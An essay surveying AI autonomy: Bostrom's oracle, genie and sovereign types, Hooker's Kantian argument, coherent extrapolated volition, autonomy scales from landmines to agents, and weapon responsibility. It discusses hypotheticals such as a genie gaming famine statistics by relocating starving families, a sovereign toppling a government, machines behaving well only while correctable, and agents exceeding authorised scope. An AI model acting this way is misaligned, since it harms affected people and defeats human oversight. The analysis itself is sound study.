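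| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | What to ask, and what to do about the answer |
| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for another | What to command |
| Sovereign | Acts by itself, possibly towards long-range objectives | Perhaps nothing, once it is running |
| Tool | Performs a function without any design for pursuing goals | What to use it for |

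Bostrom thinks the castes are equal in intelligence and ultimate capabilities, because each could more or less imitate the others. For example, an oracle could answer a question about what a sovereign would do next, and a sovereign could decide only to answer questions.

A machine does not have to be powerful to belong to a caste. Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a narrow superintelligent oracle because it is better than any human at arithmetic. *Superintelligence 15* notes that an AI with an office job and no plans for world domination would be a sovereign. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* describes the extreme case of autonomy, an AI intended "to neither require nor accept further direction".

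On the ten-level scale of automation, an oracle that suggests plans is at about levels 2 to 4, a genie that describes its plan and waits for approval is at level 5, and a sovereign that ignores everyone is at level 10. A genie that acts straight away is harder to place because a person chooses the end and the machine chooses all the means, and the scale doesn't distinguish between choosing ends and choosing means.

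Unlike the other castes, tools do not pursue goals. *Superintelligence 15* therefore suggests two axes, goal-directedness and human oversight. A map program has no goals, and its user makes every decision. A program that turned scientific papers into popular books, also without goals, would have hardly any oversight.

A very powerful question-answering system, or oracle, may need goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that an oracle must decide what to investigate and how to think, which requires goals. Defenders of tools in the reading group reply that the danger lies in acting without a prompt, and that a system is safer if it does nothing until asked, even if it can be described as having a goal. Both points seem right, but an oracle that waits for questions can still cause harm through its answers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) classes a language model that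 answers questions in a lasting world as an agent whose actions are its text. If an oracle tells a finance minister that a bank will fail, depositors may hear of it and withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail.

### One famine, three machines

Suppose the rains have failed and a minister asks a superintelligence to help end a famine.

As an oracle, it recommends that the government buy grain abroad before prices rise, give cash to families in districts where the markets still have food, and offer a rebel commander a ceasefire so that lorries can reach the north. Nothing happens until people act, so the minister can reject the ceasefire, show the plan to aid workers, or ask how it would affect food prices in the country next door. But she can't easily tell what the oracle left out, and if it considered forty plans and mentioned one, it made most of the choice for her.

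A superintelligent system acting as a genie carries out a command, such as the order "End the famine" from a minister. The minister chooses the goal, but the system decides which villages get food first and what to do about merchants who hoard grain.

A genie that obeys her exact words could also do something terrible. UN agencies classify an area as in famine only if at least a fifth of its households face an extreme lack of food, among other criteria. Suppose 40% of households in one district are starving, and nobody is starving in three neighbouring districts of the same size. The genie could move three-quarters of the starving households to the neighbouring districts, divided equally among them. About 14% of households in the first district and 9% in each of the others would then be starving, so no district would officially be in famine, even though the same people were still starving.

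Bostrom would prefer a genie that tries to understand what people mean, and suggests that it could describe its plan before acting. The minister would surely stop the relocation if she saw it in such a preview. But *Superintelligence 15* points out that a preview of a large plan has to be short, so the genie must choose which details to mention. The preview helps if the genie suspects that the minister would object to a detail but isn't sure. If the genie is wrong about what she values, it won't know which details to show her.

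A superintelligent system acting as a sovereign doesn't need a minister to tell it what to do. If its objective is human welfare, it may notice dry soil in March, buy grain in April and prevent a famine before the government has met. It might also conclude that the government's war is the main cause of hunger and bring the government down, or that the money would save more lives if spent on malaria in another country. People may be unable to stop it, even though nobody asked it to consider these options.

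*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes both genies and sovereigns as obviously dangerous. Bostrom thinks sovereigns are less clearly the most dangerous type than they seem, because what an oracle or a genie is used for depends on its user. For example, a minister who wanted to starve part of the country, as governments have sometimes done, could ask an oracle how to do it, whereas a sovereign that cared about human welfare would refuse to help. Arbital similarly describes fully autonomous AI as the hardest kind to build well but the one with the least moral hazard.

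The castes may not stay separate for long. If the minister tells the genie to make sure that nobody in the country ever goes hungry again, the command has no end point, and the genie becomes something like a sovereign. Human approval also takes time. If a rival ministry's sovereign buys the grain while her system waits for approval, the minister has a reason to stop requiring it. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that economic and practical pressure of this sort will push developers towards fully autonomous agents, even though oracles might reach superhuman performance without being agents in the usual sense.

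### Hooker's argument that an autonomous machine must be ethical

If sovereigns are likely, it would be good news if they were bound to be ethical. John Hooker, a professor of business ethics and operations research, thinks that they would be if they had Kantian autonomy. His argument, from the article with Kim and from an earlier version that Hooker wrote alone, goes roughly as follows:

1. Behaviour is an action only if it has two explanations, one in terms of causes, such as circuits or brain cells, and one in terms of the agent's reasons.
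2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. The validity of a reason doesn't depend on who has it. If an agent takes its reasons to justify an action, it must accept that they would justify the same action by anyone else to whom they apply.
4. Its reasons are therefore coherent only if they pass certain tests. They must be consistent with everyone who has them acting on them, and the plan must not interfere with the plans of other agents.
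5. Ethical principles are nothing more than tests of this kind.
6. So unethical behaviour is never an autonomous action, and a machine with Kantian autonomy is ethical.

Premise 1 excludes a mosquito, because nobody can sensibly explain its bite by its deliberations. The premise could include a household robot that doesn't wash the dishes and, when asked why, replies that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to avoid water. The robot could qualify even if its owner knows exactly how its program produced that reply, because Hooker requires only that the explanation by reasons also works.

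For premise 4, Hooker and Kim give the example of a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren to save time when there is no emergency. If every ambulance did this, other drivers would ignore sirens and no time would be saved, so the reason would defeat itself. Hooker and Kim argue that a designer can't avoid this result with a very narrow rule, such as using the siren only between two particular places from nine to ten in the morning, because the test applies to the real reason, which is still the general one of saving time.

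Hooker infers that superintelligent machines with Kantian autonomy wouldn't take over and oppress people, because doing so would violate people's autonomy. Hooker also infers that they wouldn't reprogram themselves to escape ethics, since that would be unethical too.

Premise 2 is probably the weakest. A man who sells forged concert tickets because he wants money has a reason that fails the test in premise 4, since nobody would buy tickets if everyone with that reason forged them. Yet his wanting the money still explains what he did. Hooker himself accepts that a reason can explain an action even if it is a bad reason.

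Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds. If a superintelligence covered the world's farmland with solar panels and billions of people starved, then on Hooker's account it would have merely behaved, like a mosquito, and not acted autonomously. Classifying the machine this way wouldn't reduce the harm, and the argument gives no reason to expect that engineers will build autonomous machines instead.

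Hooker and Kim largely accept this. They distinguish between Kantian autonomy and mere independence from human control, and want laws and standards to ensure that machines have both or neither. Read this way, their argument is advice about design, and the tests would do some good. For example, the starvation-by-relocation plan would fail them because it interferes with the plans of families who never agreed to move. Hooker also admits that some machines, like some children, will turn out to be "clever scoundrels", so people will still need safeguards.

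A superintelligence that passed all the tests might still be hard to live with. Hooker holds that coercion which prevents only unethical behaviour doesn't violate anyone's autonomy. People can rarely coerce so precisely, so they put criminals in prison, which also stops them from doing many innocent things. A superintelligence could be precise enough to let a man live as he pleased except for blocking every false tax return and every convenient lie, and Hooker's rule wouldn't forbid this.

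Hooker compares throwing out an autonomous robot to murder, but says its owner may switch it off for repairs because a fully autonomous robot would consent. People who relied on an off switch as their last safeguard would therefore depend on the robot agreeing with them about what counts as a fault.

### Intelligence, goals and life plans

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means something like skill at finding means to ends. A machine could be brilliant at planning and have making as many paper clips as possible as its only final goal.

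The thesis doesn't contradict Hooker, because he makes no claim about intelligence in this sense. But it means we can't use his argument to predict that a superintelligence will become ethical as it gets more intelligent. A Kantian might reply that a very intelligent machine would notice when its reasons were incoherent. Perhaps it would, but noticing wouldn't necessarily change its behavior. A machine could explain perfectly why making paper clips doesn't justify killing and still go on killing, just as a con man can know that he couldn't defend his conduct and continue anyway.

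The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than people sometimes assume, because it is a claim about what is possible, not what is likely. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, points out that human psychology is compatible with becoming a psychopathic murderer, but that parents can do a good deal to prevent their children from becoming one.

To have goals of its own, a superintelligence would have to form and revise its own life plan, which is Wheeler's condition for full autonomy. Such an agent would have pro-attitudes, roughly the desires, values and beliefs by which it approves of things or prefers them, and would have to adopt new ones when the evidence supported them. Wheeler thinks a machine may be able to do this, since one proposal is that the brain does it through Bayesian inference, a standard method for revising probabilities that has long been used in AI. Explaining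 what would make the plan the machine's own is harder, and seems to require an account of the self and possibly of consciousness.

Hooker allows engineers to choose a machine's goals in advance, provided that it acts on coherent reasons, because nature and society choose many of ours. A machine that could never revise those goals might meet Hooker's conditions but would fail Wheeler's test. Wheeler also allows for a fully autonomous machine whose life plan has "psychopathic tendencies", which is impossible on Hooker's account. Wheeler ends with a hope similar to Hooker's, that a machine able to reflect on how its actions affect others, and to revise its plans accordingly, might be safer than a simpler one. He adds that it would need real understanding of people and empathy for them.

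A machine that pursues somebody else's goal too literally can do as much harm as one with its own agenda, so Wheeler's suggestion that the threat arises only with full autonomy is doubtful. The genie that relocates starving families, for example, has no life plan and got its goal from a minister.

### What people would want on reflection

If neither intelligence nor autonomy guarantees good values, someone has to supply them, and the Athenian's case suggests that supplying today's values could be a mistake. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence should instead work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had reflected together for longer, and then act on the wishes they would share. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. A participant in *Superintelligence 15* says that this approach takes everyone into account and ought to work even if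 the machine's creators are partly mistaken about human values.

In the famine, the machine would work out whether citizens would want the north to get food if they had met the families there and understood how the war began, rather than count how many want that now. Many who now say "let them starve" might change their minds.

People's wishes might not all change in the same direction, though. After years of honest reflection, some people might conclude that animals matter as much as humans, and others that they hardly matter. The machine could act only where the reflective wishes agree, but then it may offer little help on the questions where people most need it. Someone also has to decide whose wishes count at the start, and how much a person can change before the result is no longer what *she* would want.

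Checking the machine's answer is even harder, because nobody has done the reflecting that would show what the right answer is. If its answer were that people would, on reflection, want to abolish private cars, critics could compare it only with their present, unreflective opinions.

### Moral deference

Even if a machine were a better moral judge than anyone alive, it would seem odd to follow its moral advice on trust alone. Philosophers call this the problem of moral deference. A patient can sensibly take two tablets on a doctor's instructions without knowing any pharmacology. But if a woman asks the machine whether she may put her father in a care home against his wishes, she may believe its answer of "no" without seeing why. She may then do the right thing, but she can't explain it to her brother or tell whether the answer still holds after her father has a fall. She also seems to deserve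 less credit than someone who understood the reasons.

One reply is that people already defer on moral questions. Kenward and Sinclair report that even non-religious Jews sometimes ask rabbis to make medical decisions for them. This can be reasonable, especially for someone exhausted by a relative's illness. But people can get a second opinion from another rabbi, and one rabbi's mistake affects only a few families. If billions of people asked the same superintelligence, a single mistake could affect all of them.

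Another reply is that deferring to a machine is less of a problem when other people bear the consequences. A starving child has no reason to care whether the minister understood the plan that fed him. This is convincing where everyone agrees on the aim and only the means are in doubt. It is less convincing when the machine has to choose which of two children to feed, because people can't check whether its moral judgement is reliable. They can judge a doctor by the patients who recovered, but there is no record quite like that for moral advice.

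The oracle could explain its reasons so that the woman could understand the answer for herself, which is the best remedy in ordinary cases. But a superintelligence could presumably also give her a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer, so her feeling of understanding would be weak evidence that the answer was right.

### Whether machines would freeze present norms

Kenward and Sinclair worry that moral machines would hold back moral progress. They have in mind all machines that make or advise on moral decisions, including self-driving cars, and not superintelligence in particular. Their argument has roughly these steps:

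1. Engineers have to give such machines some set of values. Principles that nearly everyone accepts, such as human rights, are too general to settle whether a car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian.
2. People trust and prefer machines that share their moral judgements, so companies will tend to build in the values that already prevail.
3. People come to rely on automatic systems and lose some of their ability and motivation to question them.
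4. Moral progress has usually come from minorities who persuaded the majority by argument, example and self-sacrifice.
5. When people leave decisions to machines, these methods have less influence on what they do.
6. So moral machines risk fixing present norms in place.

They compare the result to "frozen accidents" in English employment law, where rules that once suited masters and servants survived into a time of employers and employees, partly because later law relied on them. Their most urgent example is the environment. Many Europeans claim to care about it as much as about other people, but don't act that way. A machine that based its advice on how people actually behave might reassure them that they were doing enough.

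Engineers could give machines more progressive values, but Kenward and Sinclair see two difficulties. A small group of engineers would be choosing everyone's moral future, with less legitimacy than if they reflected existing norms. Users might also resent such machines, because people tend to belittle those who seem morally superior and discount the views of outsiders, and a machine could easily seem to be both.

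The argument is plausible for products that compete for customers. Kenward and Sinclair say the size of the risk is hard to judge, because few machines made moral decisions when they wrote in 2021. They also say that progressive machines might sometimes help. Companies have since begun to replace their language models every few months, so today's norms needn't last as long in a machine as they did in employment law. But campaigners who want to change those norms now have to persuade a few companies as well as the public.

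A sovereign wouldn't need customers, so step 2 of the argument would no longer apply to it, and it could act without persuading anyone. But if its makers gave it fixed values, the freeze could be permanent. A sovereign built in 1800 to enforce the respectable opinion of the day might have kept women from voting forever, because nobody could have changed its policy by lobbying a minister or winning an election.

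Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to let a machine reach conclusions that go beyond present norms. The further the conclusions move from those norms, though, the more trust people have to place in the machine. A machine tied to what people now believe is easier to check, but it is also more likely to preserve their mistakes.

One way to reduce both worries is to let machines help without making the moral decision. Kenward and Sinclair suggest that automatic systems can support decisions without computing moral values. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly proposes building controllable tools and passive oracles instead of superintelligence, including oracles that avoid questions about what to do. The minister could ask where grain prices will rise next month and decide for herself whom to feed first, though a forecast that covered only the south would already have partly determined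 her decision.

### Agar's doubts about the urgency

Agar thinks that people should worry less about an unfriendly superintelligence, and that delaying AI research would be a mistake. He accepts that a superintelligence that wanted to exterminate humanity would be nearly impossible to stop. But he says Bostrom's thought experiments support only this claim, and not the claim that progress in AI is likely to produce such a superintelligence.

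He also distinguishes problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't. In 2015, the best electric car he knew of could travel 435 km on one charge, and it was reasonable to expect 600 km without a breakthrough. But it would be silly to build cages for live tyrannosaurs in the hope that someone will invent time travel. He considers control of a superintelligence a problem of the first kind, because he expects the same research that creates the problem to solve it.

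Agar's main reason is that machines will become capable agents gradually. Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar calls such a machine a clumsy agent. If it forms a bad goal, it will pursue that goal badly, so people will notice and reprogram it, much as parents correct a child, and he expects them to have plenty of chances to try again.

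Events have partly supported him. Cars with a range of over 600 km are now on sale, and machines have gradually become agents. Today's AI agents can plan a trip to Christchurch and, if their users allow it, book the flights. They are still imperfect enough that people catch some of their misconduct, as when agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026.

Other parts of Agar's case have aged badly. The length of the software tasks that AI models can finish alone has recently doubled every few months, which leaves much less time to correct the models than parents have to correct children. Agar expected programmers to "rewrite any offending lines of code", but no line of code contains a language model's values. He also assumed that, at least for some time, people would supply the agency and computers would remain tools. Companies now compete to sell agents that need less supervision. Agar could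 treat concern about superintelligence as eccentric, like concern about an invasion from space, but that comparison is hard to maintain now.

Bad goals in a machine may also be harder to detect than the faults in the battery example. When a battery falls short, the car stops and the engineers know at once. A capable machine with bad goals might behave well for as long as people were able to correct it, a failure of testing that Shulman and his co-authors describe. Gradual progress therefore helps only if the faults show up before the machine becomes very capable.

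Agar suggests another safeguard, in which many AIs of different abilities would restrain one another, as law-abiding people restrain criminals. This could work well if the machines had different makers and weaknesses. But companies often run thousands of copies of one model, and a copy that supervises another is likely to share its blind spots.

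## Whether the factors form a single scale

A sovereign that ignored everyone would rank above a landmine on almost any scale of autonomy, but it is less clear that every other machine fits on a line between them. One machine ranks above another under every weighting of the three factors (the machine's share of the decisions, their complexity, and its likeness to the human moral mind) only if it is at least as high on all three and higher on at least one.

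If the three factors varied independently and no two machines tied, each machine in a pair would have a one in eight chance of being higher than the other on all three. People could then rank only a quarter of all pairs this way, so a single scale is plausible only if the factors tend to rise together.

### Eight machines compared

The table grades eight machines from 0 to 4 on each factor. For the share of decisions, 0 means a person makes all of them and 4 means nobody can step in. For complexity, 0 is a single fixed response and 4 is beyond any human. For likeness, 0 means moral considerations play no part and 4 matches a normal adult. The grades are rough judgements, and only their order matters. A question mark shows that a grade is disputed.

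| Machine | Share of decisions | Complexity | Likeness to the human moral mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tripwire landmine | 4? Nobody can stop it once a soldier has armed it | 0 One trigger and one response | 0 Treats everyone alike |
| Remotely piloted drone | 1 Holds its course, but an operator chooses and fires | 1 Stabilises itself and follows a route | 0 The operator supplies the judgement |
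| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | 3 Fires by itself, but the crew can stop it | 2 Tracks and sorts fast objects | 0 Judges speed and direction only |
| Self-driving car with no driver | 3 Drives itself, but people can stop it | 3 Interprets traffic and predicts what others will do | 1? Has built-in safety rules, and might weigh harms |
| Chatbot giving moral advice | 1 The user asks and then decides | 3 Handles almost any situation that people can describe | 3? Weighs considerations, but perhaps not for moral reasons |
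| AI agent working unattended | 3 Nobody approves its steps, but people can shut it down | 3 Plans and carries out long tasks | 3? Uses the same kind of model as the chatbot |
| Oracle | 1? People choose the questions and whether to act | 4 Far exceeds human experts | 3? Could understand morality without caring about it |
| Sovereign | 4 Accepts no further direction | 4 Far exceeds human experts | 3? As for the oracle |

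The Phalanx gets a 3 for its share of the decisions because its crew can intervene. Horowitz (2016) likewise counts close-in systems of this type among the few weapons with human-supervised autonomy.

The test ranks 17 of the 28 possible pairs. The sovereign ranks above all the others, and the landmine can't be ranked against anything else. The rest form two lines that both start with the drone and end with the sovereign. One runs through the Phalanx, the car and the AI agent, which act on the world with little human help. The other runs through the chatbot and the oracle, which only give advice. The agent ranks above the chatbot, but no other machine in the middle of one line can be ranked against one in the middle of the other. For example, a Phalanx can fire without human approval, but a chatbot can discuss whether firing would be right, so neither is higher on every factor.

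Six of the 11 unranked pairs involve the landmine. The test ranks it below the sovereign but can't rank it against anything else, even the drone, although people usually put it at the bottom of the scale.

The landmine and the oracle are the most extreme pair. The oracle might understand economics, medicine and moral philosophy better than anyone alive, yet it has no effect until somebody asks it a question and acts on the answer. The mine understands nothing, but once laid it can kill without further human action. Someone drafting a treaty on human control might reasonably call the mine more autonomous, and someone tracking progress in AI might reasonably choose the oracle, even if they agree on every fact about both machines.

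Adding up the grades doesn't settle which machine is more autonomous, because the grades show only an order. The oracle's total is 8 and the mine's is 4, but the steps for the share of decisions could just as well be numbered 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The machines would stay in the same order on that factor, but the mine's total would rise to 10, above the oracle's 8.

Some results depend on the disputed grades. Sauer thinks that a tripwire mine selects nobody, so he might give it a 0 for its share of the decisions. The mine would then rank at the bottom, where people expect to find it, but five other pairs would remain unranked. If officials always followed the oracle's advice, one could raise its share to 3. The oracle would then rank above the Phalanx, the car and the agent, but still not above the mine, because an official could refuse the advice.

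Whether the sovereign ranks at the top depends on what likeness to the moral mind means. If it includes acting on moral reasons as well as understanding them, a sovereign whose only goal was to make paper clips might score 0 on this factor. The test could then no longer rank it above the car, the chatbot, the agent or the oracle.

### Frameworks that keep the factors apart

One way to deal with unranked pairs is to report each factor separately. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang and Messina, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes measures along three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. Mission complexity includes planning, collaboration and situational awareness.

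Separating the mission from the environment improves on a single measure of complexity. A robot mower does the same job on an empty football pitch and on a school field at lunchtime, and may need equally little help from its owner, but the children make the school field much harder to deal with. The framework has no axis for moral capacities.

According to roboticlab.eu's *Autonomy levels*, ALFUS is still a model of how to combine several measurements into one level, which brings back the problem of how to weight them. Readers can also overlook the other axes. Hooker and Kim, for instance, cite the work behind ALFUS as treating the level of autonomy simply as the level of independence from the operator.

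Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, would rather stop looking for a unified set of levels. In an article for War on the Rocks, he argues that people use "autonomy" for three independent things: the command relationship between human and machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision the machine takes over. He also presented three dimensions of autonomy to a UN meeting on conventional weapons, in a statement that the think tank CNAS (2015) published.

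Scharre's first two dimensions closely match the share of decisions and complexity, but his third, the type of decision, differs from likeness to a moral mind. A landmine and a coffee maker with a timer are both simple devices that act alone, and neither has any moral capacities. A scale of moral agency therefore misses the important difference between them, which is that the landmine kills people. But types of decision don't form a natural order, except perhaps by how much harm a mistake would do. It is hard to say, for example, whether choosing a patient's treatment is a higher type of decision than choosing a convoy's route.

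The machine's share of the decisions may not be a single factor either. Porter's *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021) divides machine autonomy into independence from direct human intervention, from continuous human oversight, and from explicit human instruction. One of her examples is a robot that helps elderly care home residents stand up and adjusts its pressure and speed to each person. When one resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists, although nobody told it to use that much force. Another example is a missile that finds and destroys a munitions factory by itself while a command centre monitors it.

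The landmine shows why Porter's distinctions matter. It operates without intervention or oversight, but it is about as dependent on explicit instruction as a machine can be, because its maker fixed its only response. The lifting robot may work with a nurse in the room but depend less on instructions than the mine. So the test can fail to rank two machines even when it covers only how people and machines divide decisions.

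Some definitions also require independence from the designer. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, notes that several use a principle from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook: an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own perception and learning. By that standard the landmine has almost no autonomy, although Hellström calls it fully autonomous. The review itself lists attributes of AI agents separately, including goal complexity and "temporal coherence", which concerns memory.

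### Profiles of AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each AI agent a profile of four grades, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is how much the agent can affect its environment. Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through breaking a goal into subgoals, to generating goals without limit. Generality runs from one speciality, such as a single game, to every human cognitive task. They graded four systems, two of which are language models now several generations old.

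| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Three of the six pairs fail the test. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but ranks lower on every other factor. The Waymo car has more autonomy and efficacy than either language model but less generality, since it can only drive. In the other three pairs, Claude ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the car ranks above AlphaGo.

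An agent's profile can change when people give the same model new tools, since being able to operate other software raises its efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing agents regularly for each use.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grade for efficacy also contains an implicit weighting, however. It combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, mediated by people or physical. Once an agent can have some effect, each step up on either scale raises the grade by one. A program with complete control of a simulated city therefore gets the same grade, 3, as a robot that can make only small changes in a real one. Most people would worry more about the robot if the small change were unlocking a prison door. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grades initial guidance and accept that the weights may need adjusting.

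None of the four grades measures moral capacities. A surgical robot that understood a patient's fear and one that didn't could have identical profiles.

### The case against levels

The objections so far concern rankings that mix several factors, but the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) objected to levels themselves. The board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many studies on "levels of autonomy" that the Department of Defense had funded and told it to stop using such levels.

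It argued that people had misread Sheridan's levels, which he meant as terms for describing how a person and a computer were working together at a given moment. Military planners had turned them into a roadmap, as if each vehicle stayed at one level for a whole mission and each level were the next thing to build. In practice a vehicle, like the hospital triage system, can be at several levels at once.

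The board's main complaint was that engineers who design for a higher level concentrate on the machine and neglect the people working with it. The Predator drone collected so much data that the number of analysts had to rise by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. A drone could advance by several levels without reducing the number of people needed, and might even increase it by collecting more data.

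The board proposed looking at each design in three ways instead of using levels. Designers should consider which tasks people and computers do at each rank, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and how this division changes from launch to landing. They should also consider how improving one part of the system may make another worse. For example, software that finds the best route for an expected mission may work badly when the weather or the target changes. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) shows that the Pentagon was still presenting this framework to industry three years later.

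This is good advice for people who design drones. But the board overstated its case when it claimed that people supervise all autonomous systems to some degree and that fully autonomous systems don't exist. It was thinking of unmanned vehicles, but nobody supervises a tripwire mine in an abandoned field. Its framework also doesn't help compare a drone with a chatbot, though the board never intended it to.

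eVTOL News, an aviation magazine, carries a different objection, that "autonomous" has no degrees. For any particular task, either the machine works without supervision or it doesn't. This would simplify things, but it puts very different arrangements together, such as a supervisor with ten minutes to veto an action and one with half a second. Even if each task were all or nothing, machines would still differ in how many tasks they performed alone, and which ones.

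### What coarse levels are good for

The usual defence of levels is that people need simple words for different arrangements, even if the boundaries are rough. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, distinguish weapons with a human in, on or out of the loop. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* argues that although these are matters of degree, the categories let military planners, lawmakers and human rights groups treat the types differently. For example, when a delegate at a treaty meeting says "out of the loop", the others know roughly which weapons she means.

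Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a similar case for grades of autonomy. Without such grades, regulators might apply the same standard to very different agents, which would burden the harmless ones or leave the dangerous ones without enough oversight. They suggest that an agent with little autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

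The quality of a definition depends on its purpose, as Lundgren and Wood illustrate with the yellow Labrador. A geneticist might define it by its species and the genes for its coat, and someone else as a dog traditionally used to retrieve shot birds. Similarly, a scale that is useless for designing a drone could be good for deciding which drones need a permit.

Levels work best when the machines are otherwise alike. SAE's levels for cars are useful mainly because the cars all do much the same job, so a driver who hears "level 3" learns whether she may look away from the road. The levels are less reliable when the job varies, as with the campus shuttle that ranks above a car on a motorway. A scale that also included mines and chatbots would be even less useful to her.

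A level of autonomy is also more informative if it is stated for a specific function. Lundgren and Wood suggest stating a weapon's level separately for finding, tracking and attacking a target, among other steps. They think it much less troubling for a machine to track a target that a person has identified than to find one for a person to track.

The Pentagon kept using coarse categories after the board's advice. Later in 2012, Directive 3000.09 distinguished semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones, and counted operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. That seems a reasonable compromise, since officials have to draw a line somewhere to decide which weapons need special approval.

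### Why the range still looks like one line

The phrase "from landmines to superintelligence" suggests a steady increase in autonomy, and people often describe the development of machines this way. Air & Space Forces Magazine, for example, says the Predator and Reaper drones can be seen as "just a waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems".

The levels seem to form a single scale largely because of the archetypes, the examples chosen to stand for them. Someone might illustrate a scale with the landmine, the Phalanx, the self-driving car, the AI agent and the sovereign. In the table of eight machines, the grades for these five are 0, 2, 3, 3, 4 for complexity and 0, 0, 1, 3, 3 for likeness to the moral mind. Neither falls, so the series looks like progress along one dimension. But the machine's share of the decisions, which is the factor closest to the operational sense of "autonomy",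 doesn't climb with them. Its grades are 4, 3, 3, 3, 4.

Complexity and moral likeness often rise together because moral responses can take a good deal of processing. A care robot, for example, has to recognise a patient's fear before it can respond to it. But a more complex machine isn't necessarily more like a moral agent. AlphaGo's decisions were far more complex than those of MedEthEx, a program that advises on medical ethics, yet MedEthEx is more like a moral agent. MedEthEx can be fairly simple because people have already described the case to it in terms it can use.

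Scales rarely use two machines as neighbouring archetypes when one is more complex but lower in moral likeness. The selection of eight machines in the table has the same bias, as it includes no such pair. Adding AlphaGo and MedEthEx would create an unranked pair of this kind, even if the landmine were left out.

The same table can also support the opposite conclusion. Across the landmine, remotely piloted drone, chatbot and oracle, the scores for complexity (0, 1, 3, 4) and moral likeness (0, 0, 3, 3) again rise, but the machines' share of the decisions falls (4, 1, 1, 1). Someone who knew only these four examples might conclude that people gain control over machines as the machines become more sophisticated.

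## What responsibility and law take from a machine's level

The three factors don't rise together, so anyone who ties blame or liability to a machine's "autonomy" has to decide which factor matters. The best-known attempt, Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), concerns weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft aims accurately and has clear orders. It has a reason for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but not one that could justify the killing. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they could charge when an AI flies the aircraft.

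### Whom to blame for the bombing

Set out in premises, his case against using such a weapon is this:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths.
2. They can't fairly blame the programmers, who neither predicted nor controlled the weapon's choice.
3. They can't fairly blame the commanding officer, whose orders influenced the choice but didn't determine it.
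4. They can't blame the machine, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and nobody can punish something that doesn't suffer.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. So it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow defends premise 1 by appealing to respect. He thinks an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents, so the premise condemns only weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, replies that some philosophers think a soldier who poses an unjust threat is liable to attack, whoever or whatever attacks him. That view might excuse a machine that destroys an advancing tank, but not one that kills surrendering soldiers, which is when people most want someone to answer for the killing.

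Sparrow supports premise 2 by comparing blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. A machine that learns may make choices that its programmers never encouraged. But unlike parents, the makers of a weapon can hold it back for another year of testing. If they release it knowing that they can't predict what it will do, people can reasonably blame them for that decision. Sparrow would answer that the makers may have warned the army, which then took on the risk.

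Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders long-range shelling is responsible if a shell lands off target, because the officer accepted that risk when he gave the order. But he denies that a weapon that chooses its own targets is merely an unreliable shell. Leveringhaus thinks this view too easily excuses the people who deploy the weapon, since they know it may do something unforeseen and impose that risk on everyone nearby. Bellaby (2021) goes further in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*. He distinguishes acting autonomously from having autonomy, which would include the ability to reflect on instructions and reject them. A weapon that only acts autonomously still carries out its operators' will, so they are responsible for everything it does, including acts they couldn't foresee or prevent. Bellaby regards this burden as a reason not to use such weapons.

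Responsibility for taking a risk is different from responsibility for a killing. An officer who sends out a weapon that has a one in ten chance of bombing prisoners is reckless, and a court could punish him for it. If every test had put the chance at one in a million, he may have done nothing wrong, even though the weapon killed prisoners. The responsibility gap is therefore smaller than Sparrow suggests, but some of it remains.

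He also relies on a strong sense of "autonomous". He argues that people cannot blame anyone else for an autonomous agent's actions, because those actions come from ends the agent has in some sense chosen. Most of the weapons that armies want are autonomous only in the operational sense, so the case for excusing the officer has to rest on their unpredictability alone.

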